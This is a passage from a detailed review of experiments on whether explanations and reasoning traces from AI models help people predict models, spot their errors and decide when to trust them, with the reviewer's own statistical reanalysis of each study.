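| 3 | 1,000 | Estimated all prices before hearing of the model | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
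| 4 | 800 | Saw the model's price without predicting it | Less correction (p < 0.001), but no clear difference after a warning |

These results contradict the idea that people will correct a model's errors if they can predict its outputs. But the first two experiments do not quite establish this alone, because the reported tests combined everyone who saw a formula, including both the people who predicted the model best and those who predicted it worst. The fourth experiment mostly resolves this problem, since it used only the two-fact model and people who saw the formula still corrected the model's errors less. Participants were not asked to predict the model's price, so we have to infer from the earlier experiments that seeing the formula helped them predict it.

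Predicting the model's output correctly may have contributed to the problem. In the first two experiments, people could see their own prediction of the model's price while they made their final estimate. Those who knew the two-fact formula had correctly predicted that the model would give a very high price, and seeing that number may have pulled their estimate upwards. Those without a formula often assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they predicted a lower price. Although they were wrong about the model, their prediction was a better starting point for estimating the apartment's price.

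This cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody predicted the model's price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula also distracted people from the apartment itself. The difference largely disappeared when a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which supports their view. Visible arithmetic may also have made the price seem justified. The message would have countered that too, since it told people to consider the layout.

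These findings have limited generality because they come from one simple model and a few unusual apartments, and all the errors studied were overestimates. For a milder case with two bathrooms, the first three experiments found no significant difference in how closely people followed the model.

The researchers themselves used the formula to find the flaw. They saw that the model gave too much weight to extra bathrooms and designed the test apartments accordingly. Someone who studies a transparent model to look for failures may therefore find them, even if someone using it to price apartments does not.

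### The same explanations in a prediction test and a real decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether success at prediction carries over to decisions. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain percentage, and was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

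In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from a photograph, an explanation and the true fat content. Because they knew the true answer and there were only two possible decisions, predicting the AI's decision meant predicting whether it would be right.

Average accuracy was 64% with either type of explanation. Someone who always expected the AI to be right would have scored 75%. When the explanation was wrong, as when the AI mistook beets for bacon, accuracy was only 40% with similar plates and 41% with ingredients.

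In the second experiment, different people judged the fat content themselves. They saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, but not the true value.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Own decision when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The 15-point difference between the displays when the AI was wrong (p = 0.01) did not show up in the prediction test, so a developer who relied on that test would have considered the two displays equally good. Relying on people's opinions would have been worse, because 63% of those making real decisions preferred the AI that listed ingredients, whose errors they accepted more often.

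Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly identical designs and got the same main results. They think the tasks require different amounts of attention, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision but can accept a recommendation without reading further. Lists of ingredients took more effort to interpret, so people may have been more inclined to skip them.

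A small follow-up study is consistent with this. Eight of 11 people who explained their reasoning aloud while making the same kind of decision preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction test. Speaking aloud may have made them think harder about the explanations, but such a small group, mostly graduate students, could also have had different preferences to begin with.

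## Checking a language model's answer by reading its reasoning

An attention map does not state a model's answer, so researchers could hide the answer and ask people to predict whether it was right. A language model's reasoning trace usually contains the answer. In an example from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model counts a football player's field goals in the last quarter of a game. The trace mentions two field goals and concludes that he kicked two before giving the final answer as 2, so deleting the final answer would not hide it. Most experiments with language models therefore show people both the trace and the answer and ask them to check whether the answer is right.

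Checking a model's answer is closer to what users do, because someone who asks a chatbot for help sees the answer and has to decide whether to use it. Researchers can also ask people which step of the reasoning is wrong, which is hard to ask about a heat map.

However, answer checking is a weaker test of interpretability than forward prediction, because people can solve the problem themselves and ignore the reasoning. Even those who read the reasoning can check whether it is correct without considering whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" had little causal effect on the answers to math questions. A reader might still find a mistake in such steps, but would learn little about the model from them.

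The unaided control for this task is an answer-only condition, in which people see the question and the answer but no reasoning.

### What people can do with the answer alone

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge a model's answers to competition-level math problems. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers alone and eight others with the model's written justification. The students were correct 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with the justification.

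These percentages correspond to 127 and 123 correct judgments out of 152. If all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the justifications would run from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6. A large benefit for students like these is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students gained nothing because they could already judge the answers well. They also had three language models judge the same items. When the models judged without reasoning first, their accuracy rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the justification. This is not good evidence that justifications help weaker judges a great deal, because the researchers had deliberately chosen items so that about half of these quick answer-only judgments would be wrong, and almost any second attempt would have improved on that. When the models could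 reason before judging, justifications raised their accuracy only from 85.0% to 90.8%.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues ran a much larger preregistered experiment. Their 559 participants solved ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the full reasoning trace before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace alongside the answer. People with summaries performed about as well as people with the answer alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment on how explanations lead people to trust wrong answers, also had an answer-only group.

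Most research on presenting reasoning compares one format with another. The four experiments described next had no answer-only control, so they can show which format works better but not whether reading the reasoning helps people at all.

### Highlighting the facts a model used

Nguyen and colleagues developed a prompt that makes a language model repeat the question with tags around the key facts, and then tag the same facts where they appear in its reasoning. An interface turns the tags into colored highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the reasoning back to the question. The researchers expected this to make checking faster and more accurate.

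The researchers tested it with 63 students and 120 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. The answers came from several 2024 models, including versions of Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Each student judged ten answers, all in the same format. The researchers made the plain versions by removing the tags from the highlighted ones, so only the colors differed.

The first two rows and the times in the table are published results. The other values follow from them.

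| | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers called right | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers called wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 75.5% | 69.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Bias (c; negative means inclined to say "right") | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Average time per answer | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |

Highlighting cut the time by 24%, but it also made people more inclined to accept whatever they read. They missed 45% of the errors with highlights, compared with 28% with plain text. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones probably did not improve, and may have declined.

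The evidence is stronger for the loss on wrong answers than for the gain on right ones. The paper gives each percentage with a spread of 20 to 30 points, presumably the standard deviation between students. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for wrong answers is a loss of 4 to 30 points. For right answers, it runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 18, so highlighting may not have helped with those.

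The way the researchers handled slow responses could also have produced the gain. Students had two minutes per answer, and if they ran out of time, the researchers recorded them as having judged the answer "incorrect." These students therefore gained a point when the answer was wrong and lost one when it was right. The plain group was slower on average, and if its students ran out of time more often, the rule would have affected their scores more.

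Suppose 7% of the plain group's judgments timed out and none of the highlight group's did. Without the timeouts, the plain group would have recognized about 85% of the right answers, the same as the highlight group. It would still have caught about 70% of the wrong ones, compared with 55% for the highlight group. A small difference in timeouts could explain the whole gain on right answers but little of the loss on wrong ones.

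The errors that people missed suggest why highlights can mislead. In the football example, the model did not highlight a third field goal at the end of the game, so the colors drew attention to the two it had counted. In another example, the model copied every number from the question correctly but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights help a reader see that the model used certain facts, but they do not reveal a missing fact or a faulty calculation, and a reader who sees the colors match may stop checking too soon.

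### The base rate at which highlighting pays

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that highlights make people accept more errors, but argue that highlighting is still worthwhile because models are usually right. They estimate that it would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across five models and 17 benchmarks.

The argument depends on the base rate. If a share b of the model's answers is right, the change in people's accuracy from highlighting, in percentage points, is

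5.66 × b − 17.38 × (1 − b).

Highlighting has no effect on accuracy when b, the base rate of correct model answers, is 17.38 / 23.04, or about 75.4%. It raises accuracy above that rate and lowers it below, as for a spatial reasoning benchmark where the models were right 47% to 72% of the time.

The same calculation also makes reading the reasoning look pointless, as the last column shows.

| Base rate | Plain reasoning | Highlighted reasoning | Accepting every answer unread |
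|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 75% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 80% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95% |

When the model is right more than about 78% of the time, someone who accepts every answer is more accurate than a student who reads highlighted reasoning. Highlighting is the most accurate of the three options only when the model is right between about 75% and 78% of the time. As with the hypothetical judges earlier, someone who catches no errors can have the highest accuracy, so missed errors and false alarms are a better basis for judging highlighting.

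If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, people reading plain text would reject about 191 right answers and accept 28 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject 140 right answers and accept 45 wrong ones. Highlighting thus prevents about three false alarms for every additional wrong answer people accept. That may be worthwhile for homework help, where a false alarm wastes as much time as an error does. But highlighting does more harm than good when acting on a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be with a drug dose. If 95% of the answers were right, the threshold would be about six times.

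These figures hold only if the gain on right answers is real. If highlighting only makes people miss more errors, it lowers accuracy at every base rate, and its one advantage is speed. The figures also depend on people behaving the same way with a model that rarely fails as they did in the experiment, where half of the answers were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues warn that highlights can create a false sense of reliability, especially in medicine, law and finance.

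### Interactive displays

A team with some of the same members had more success with displays that changed more than the colors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave undergraduates solutions to grade-school math problems in four formats. Each student used only one format, and the analysis included 125 students.

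- **Plain text** presented the whole solution as ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text** showed one highlighted step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- **Interactive code** turned each step into a line of simplified program code and kept track of the values calculated so far.
- **The interactive graph** drew the numbers as boxes and the operations as arrows between them.

All three interactive formats also kept the problem in view beside the solution, with a short list of the problem's key numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted the solutions into these formats. The solutions came from an existing dataset with nine kinds of planted errors, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step, so the errors were not mistakes Claude had made itself.

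Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

| Format | Correct judgments | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures, with corrected p-values for the judgments between 0.003 and 0.047. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that the graph is the best.

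The judgment scores are hard to interpret because each student saw nine wrong solutions and only one right one. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. A format that made people more suspicious would have looked better even if it did not help them tell right solutions from wrong ones. The scores also reveal almost nothing about how often students called a right solution wrong, since that mistake could lower a student's score by only 10 points.

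Identifying the faulty step is better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would have been right at most a quarter of the time, and general suspicion does not help anyone choose the right step. The 19-point gain with the graph therefore suggests that people found more of the planted errors.

The claim about speed is much weaker. Times had a standard deviation of about 41 seconds in both the plain-text and graph groups. With roughly 30 students in each group, a 7-second difference could easily arise by chance, and no comparison between pairs of formats was significant. Yet the paper reports a significant overall difference in time, with the same test statistic and p-value (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) as for the judgments and the faulty steps. Three different measurements would hardly ever produce identical results, so at least two of these entries are probably mistakes.

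People missed more errors with highlights in the earlier experiment but found more with interactive displays in this one, which also used colored facts. Showing one step at a time may have kept students from skimming, and having to name the faulty step may have made them look harder. They also had no time limit. The interactive formats combined several features, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

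### Self-contained steps

To make a model's reasoning easier to check, Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Llama 3.3 70B write solutions as a series of self-contained steps. Each step stated its goal, the facts it relied on and its result, so that a person could check it without rereading the rest. Clicking on part of a step highlighted the earlier parts it depended on.

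A person who spotted an error could also write a correction at the faulty step, and the model would redo everything from that point. The new format hardly affected the model's accuracy on grade-school math problems (95.9%, versus 95.3% with ordinary reasoning) but made its answers about three times as long.

Schröppel recruited 122 people online and excluded 42 for failing attention checks or repeatedly copying text from the task. Of the remaining 80, 37 used the new format and 43 read ordinary reasoning. Each participant judged four answers, two right and two wrong, and the model had made the errors itself.

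| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers successfully corrected | 36% (13 people) | 60% (24 people) |
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |

People rated the new format as easier to use and more useful, but they did not check answers better with it. Both differences in performance favored ordinary reasoning, though neither was significant. The 95% interval for the effect on judgments runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of 5.

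Schröppel also used one-sided tests for the ratings, which can detect only an improvement, but two-sided tests for performance. This made it easier for a difference in ratings to count as significant. With a two-sided test, the p-value for the difference in usefulness would be about 0.09 instead of below 0.05.

The correction rates include only people who recognized at least one wrong answer, so the groups shrank to 13 and 24. With self-contained steps, 24 of 37 people recognized neither of the two wrong answers, compared with 19 of 43 who read ordinary reasoning (p ≈ 0.06). Combined with the overall scores, these counts imply that people caught between about 24% and 35% of the errors with self-contained steps, and between 36% and 56% with ordinary reasoning. Self-contained steps may therefore have made people worse at noticing errors, although a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

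Schröppel suggests that the longer answers may have canceled out the benefit of a clearer structure. The experiment cannot separate the effects of length and structure, because the new format changed both. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, used the same underlying solutions in all four formats.

The tone of a text can also lead people to rate it favorably. *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people checked factual claims. Both correct reasoning and cues that expressed certainty increased their trust and confidence.

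### Six formats for the same solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared formats that come from different ways of prompting a model. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read solutions that GPT-5 had written to problems in arithmetic, logic or factual question answering. Each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, in random order:

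- **A direct answer**, from a prompt that did not ask for reasoning.
- **Step-by-step reasoning**, from a prompt that told the model to think step by step.
- **Several attempts**, with the final answer chosen by majority vote.
- **A plan** followed by its execution.
- **Subproblems** that the model solved in order.
- **A template** for a general type of problem, applied to the one at hand.

GPT-5's direct answers still contained steps, and participants had to say which step was wrong, so these answers were not the missing answer-only control.

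The researchers kept only the 27 problems, out of 140, that GPT-5 solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. The first two columns of the table show how often people suspected an error in a faulty or a correct solution. The third covers faulty solutions in which people chose a particular step. The last shows which format people found most helpful overall; the remaining five people saw no difference.

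| Format | Errors noticed | False alarms | Faulty step identified | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 people |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 people |
| Several attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 people |
| Plan and execution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 people |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 people |
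| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 people |

People noticed 92% to 96% of the errors in every format, which leaves almost no room for one format to do better than another. The study's design probably made the errors too easy to notice, because a person who had just read several sound solutions to a problem would be suspicious of one that disagreed with them, even without following its reasoning. Users who get a single answer from a chatbot can't make that comparison.

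Lim and colleagues conclude that simple step-by-step reasoning works best for checking answers, and that the formats people prefer lead to more false alarms. There were too few false alarms to support the second claim. People raised them in 2 of 26 judgments with step-by-step reasoning and 5 of 24 with subproblems, a difference that would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.24).

The difference in how often people identified the faulty step is more convincing. They chose the right step in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step reasoning but in 12 of 21 with a plan. If the judgments were independent, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.004), but the six formats allow 15 such comparisons and the paper does not report significance tests. Plans may make the faulty step harder to identify because a mistake in a plan can reappear when the model carries it out. Two steps then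 look wrong, and people may choose the later one.

People who found the faulty step did not always understand the error. They picked the right kind of error, such as a wrong calculation or a false assumption, in only 43 of the 109 cases where they had chosen the right step. With a plan, they did so in none of 12 cases. Some of the error categories may have been confusing, but testing only whether people can locate an error can overestimate how well they understand it.

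### Longer traces and stronger models

The solutions in these experiments were short compared with the traces that reasoning models produce. The 13 traces examined in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 156 sentences each. Traces also contain abandoned attempts and corrections of earlier mistakes, so the answer can still be right when a sentence in the trace is wrong. Many users never see the full traces, because products such as ChatGPT often summarize or hide them.

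Chen and colleagues built a system that looks for errors in long reasoning traces and maps how each one affects later steps. It searches the web to check factual claims and uses a program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It found about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. People therefore still have to check each flagged sentence, because anyone who trusted every flag would reject a lot of sound reasoning.

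In interviews, 16 users rated the system 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps. The researchers did not measure whether these users judged answers more accurately with the system than without it. The ratings are weak evidence that the system helps, because people in earlier experiments gave high ratings to displays that did not help them.

The formats might also work differently with stronger models. Zhu and colleagues compared justifications from seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, using language models as judges. They calculated the judges' accuracy separately for four kinds of answer and then took the average:

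- wrong answers that a judge had accepted when it saw the answer alone
- wrong answers that the judge had rejected
- right answers that the judge had rejected
- right answers that the judge had accepted

Someone who accepts every answer scores 50% on this measure, no matter how often the model is right. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because the judges missed more of those models' errors. Training one smaller model on examples of preferred answers lowered the judges' accuracy on the first kind of answer from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes wrong answers more fluent and therefore more convincing.

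As in the 2018 comparison of image models, part of the explanation may be that better models no longer make the obvious mistakes. Grouping the answers by the judge's first impression only partly corrects for this.

The newest model in the four experiments on format was the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and participants saw only its correct solutions, some of which researchers had altered to add errors. Even Llama 3.3 70B failed only about one in 20 of the grade-school problems, so a 2026 frontier model would make very few mistakes on them. Testing people on such a model's own errors would require much harder questions, which most participants could not solve themselves.

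## When reasoning makes wrong answers more believable

Reasoning helps people check an answer only if it is more convincing when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in a May 2026 experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

### The false-trust experiment

The questions came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and covered math, physics and chemistry. The participants were high school graduates, who knew the basics of these subjects but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. Participants earned $3.00, plus $0.25 for each correct judgment.

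The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only** was the unaided control.
- **Reasoning trace** added everything R1 wrote before its answer.
- **Summary** replaced the trace with a summary of up to 250 words by another model.
- **Reasons for** added an argument that the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards.
- **Reasons for and against** added arguments on both sides.

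The researchers define false trust as the share of answers judged right that are wrong. The table's last column, discrimination, is calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Judged right | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
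| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Reasons for | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Reasons for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

In the paper's table, people who saw reasoning traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This does not support the abstract's claim that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. False trust was highest in the answer-only group. The researchers attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but the experiment was designed to study such people.

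The results section includes no significance tests. If all judgments were independent, the 95% intervals for the effect of traces would be a gain of 2 to 28 points in acceptance of right answers, and from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 17 in overall accuracy. Four of the eight questions each participant saw were the same for everyone, so one unusually persuasive trace could have changed the results considerably.

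Traces may have helped most on questions that participants said they could not solve, where accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with traces. On questions whose answer participants said they knew immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with traces. The paper does not report how many judgments these figures are based on, and the second pair is probably based on few.

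### False trust and the base rate

False trust depends on how often the model is right as well as on how well people judge. If b is the base rate, H the share of right answers that people accept, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

false trust = (1 − b) × F / [b × H + (1 − b) × F].

People who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones accept both equally often. H and F are then equal and cancel out, so false trust equals 1 − b, the model's overall error rate. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so people who could not tell the difference would have a false trust of 50%. The answer-only group came close to that, at 47.3%.

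The next table shows how false trust would change if people kept accepting the same shares of right and wrong answers while the model improved.

| Base rate | Accepting every answer | Answer only | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| 75% | 25% | 23.0% | 19.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.5% | 3.7% |

People with a false trust of only 7.4% still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so a low false trust does not show that they read carefully. The ratio F/H avoids this problem because it does not depend on the base rate. It is 1 when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and it was 0.90 with the answer alone and 0.72 with traces.

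False trust also doesn't count the right answers that people reject, so someone who accepted a single right answer and rejected everything else would have a false trust of zero. And it can fall even when people accept more wrong answers. The group given one-sided reasons accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for the answer-only group, but its false trust was lower because it accepted many more right answers.

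### Giving reasons for and against

For the two-sided condition, a model wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, without being told which it was. In the published example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as a sign error that would lead to a different option, but none that R1 had made.

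People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. The researchers conclude that only seeing both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw traces were just as accurate overall, at about 60%, and people who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

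The two-sided group accepted about 7 percentage points fewer of both the right and the wrong answers than the trace group, so the groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted any answer (bias). Two-sided reasons would therefore be preferable when accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a right answer. It is uncertain whether they work better than showing the answer alone, because the 95% interval for the difference in the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 21 points lower to 7 points higher.

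### Flaws that readers miss

After judging each answer, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it. When they called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, the figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. The published percentages imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, and 44% of the others. A trace that people found helpful was thus a weak sign of a right answer, but they treated it as a strong one. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

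The one-sided reasons received the most favorable ratings (83.0% called them helpful) and the traces received the least favorable (56.5%), even though the reasons had played no part in producing the answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw an image with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it, and the model's explanation, in which the researchers had sometimes planted an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. When a step was missing, average agreement with the verdict fell only from 4.21 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale.

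A confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39%, which would lower detection of missing steps from 39% to roughly 28%. It did not measurably change their agreement with the verdict or their trust in the model. Park and colleagues estimated the effect across sound and flawed texts together, so confident wording may make people more reluctant to report errors of any kind.

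### Measuring error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues, whose 19 students gained nothing from written justifications, propose a measure that avoids some of the problems with false trust. They define error verifiability as the degree to which a justification enables a reader to assess whether the answer is correct. Their measure is the four-group average with which they compared the seven models:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

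Each v is the raters' accuracy with the justification on one group of answers. Without the justification, a rater had accepted the wrong answers in FP and rejected those in TN, and had rejected the right answers in FN and accepted those in TP.

DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered 95.9% of a set of grade-school math problems correctly. With its justifications, raters accepted 95.0% and 99.1% of the right answers in the two groups. They rejected only 7.3% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted, and only 26.3% of those they had previously rejected. The average of these four rates is 56.9%, not far above the 50% for random guessing.

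The raters were three small language models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could reason before judging an answer without its justification, but had to reply immediately when they saw the justification. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because it best matched the students' judgments. Agreement was moderate, at about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, though Zhu and colleagues call it high.

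Because the conditions were unequal, it is hard to say how much harm the justifications did. DeepSeek-V3's justifications may have misled the raters who changed their minds about its errors, or those raters may have judged worse because they could not reason first. The absolute score is also hard to interpret, because a rater who ignored the justification and solved each problem again with 80% accuracy would score about 80% if the mistakes in the two rounds were unrelated.

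AI raters can also be easier or harder to persuade than people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that, when the image, question and answer stayed the same, ordinary plausible explanations shifted AI judges' verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberately persuasive ones.

### Better models, better writing and outside checks

Zhu and colleagues' detailed results on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, are more favorable than their conclusion that it leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse. In all eight combinations of two model families and four question sets, the final assistant scored 5 to 13 points higher on v_bal than the raw model. On average across the eight, raters became about 21 points better at recognizing right answers, but their accuracy on wrong answers fell by about 1 point.

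More accurate models did not always score lower. On competition-level math, Llama 4 Maverick was 90.3% accurate and had the highest v_bal of the seven models (83.3%). The lowest score, 51.6%, was for a model that was 98.0% accurate. That model made so few errors that half of its score probably depended on a few questions.

The researchers also rewrote the justifications of three smaller models without changing the answers. The table shows the range of changes in v_bal, in percentage points, across models and question sets.

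| Rewriting method | Math | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | −4.0 to +2.8 | −1.1 to +2.9 |
| Numbered steps | −4.7 to +3.0 | −1.4 to +3.7 |
| Shorter text | −8.0 to +2.0 | −1.1 to +4.3 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +2.4 to +8.3 | −6.9 to +3.6 |
| Oracle-rephrase | Not tested | +2.6 to +8.6 |

Changing the style did not reliably help. Making low-confidence answers sound uncertain did not reliably help either, because the models' confidence predicted their errors poorly. Hedging every answer worked about as well as hedging only the low-confidence ones.

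Reflect-and-rephrase compares an answer with alternative answers to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out steps that may be wrong. In math, an error in one solution often conflicts with the other solutions. Factual claims are harder to check this way, so oracle-rephrase uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim. It then inserts a visible note wherever the stronger model finds a mistake or cannot verify something.

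Both methods add information missing from the original justification. They are more like the direct warnings that researchers had suggested for image models than like clearer reasoning, and the rewritten text no longer describes how the model reached its answer. Zhu and colleagues tested these rewrites only on AI raters.

False trust measures how likely an answer is to be wrong once a reader has accepted it. This is useful in practice, but the result applies only at the experiment's base rate. Error verifiability gives wrong and right answers equal weight whatever the base rate, so a reader cannot score well by rejecting almost everything. However, it does not measure how risky an accepted answer is, and it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad.

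### Reasoning and knowledge that the AI lacks

People should overrule an AI more often when they have relevant information that the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing people the AI's reasoning keeps them from doing so. The 752 participants decided which fictional job candidates to hire. The correct decisions depended on education, experience and personality fit, with fit counting the most.

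Participants judged 20 candidates without seeing their fit scores, then another 20 with them. The AI never had these scores, and participants knew this. For each candidate, participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned $0.075 for each correct decision but did not learn which decisions were correct.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
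|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without fit scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with fit scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having fit scores | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

When shown fit scores, people who also saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often (p < 0.001). The scores also improved their accuracy less (p = 0.042 for brief reasoning and p = 0.002 for extensive reasoning).

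The smaller gain may overstate the harm. The gain is accuracy in the second half, with fit scores, minus accuracy in the first half, without them. Reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, and this alone would have made the gain smaller. Comparing the groups' final accuracy in the second half would better test whether reasoning made people neglect what they knew.

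The participants also did not see the AI's original reasoning. For the extensive version, the researchers told a model to write "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision" and make them read like thoughts occurring in the moment. For the brief version, they asked for one line of reasoning with a clear decision. Both versions were therefore closer to one-sided arguments than to a raw trace, which might have included doubts that would lead people to rely on their own information.

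### When accepting more answers is a benefit

An explanation that only makes people accept more of a model's answers can still raise their overall accuracy if most of those answers are right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations of AI advice in general tend to increase trust, which helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate. The hiring experiment fits this pattern, since agreeing with the AI helped participants until they had information that made them the better judges.

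People can also trust an AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct advice, while incorrect advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on 46 questions that the AI got right. On 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, but accuracy still rose overall.

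Whether more acceptance is worthwhile depends on the costs. Suppose an explanation increases the share of right answers that people accept by ΔH and the share of wrong ones by ΔF. Let V be the value of accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and C the harm of accepting a wrong one instead of rejecting it. The explanation is beneficial if

b × ΔH × V > (1 − b) × ΔF × C.

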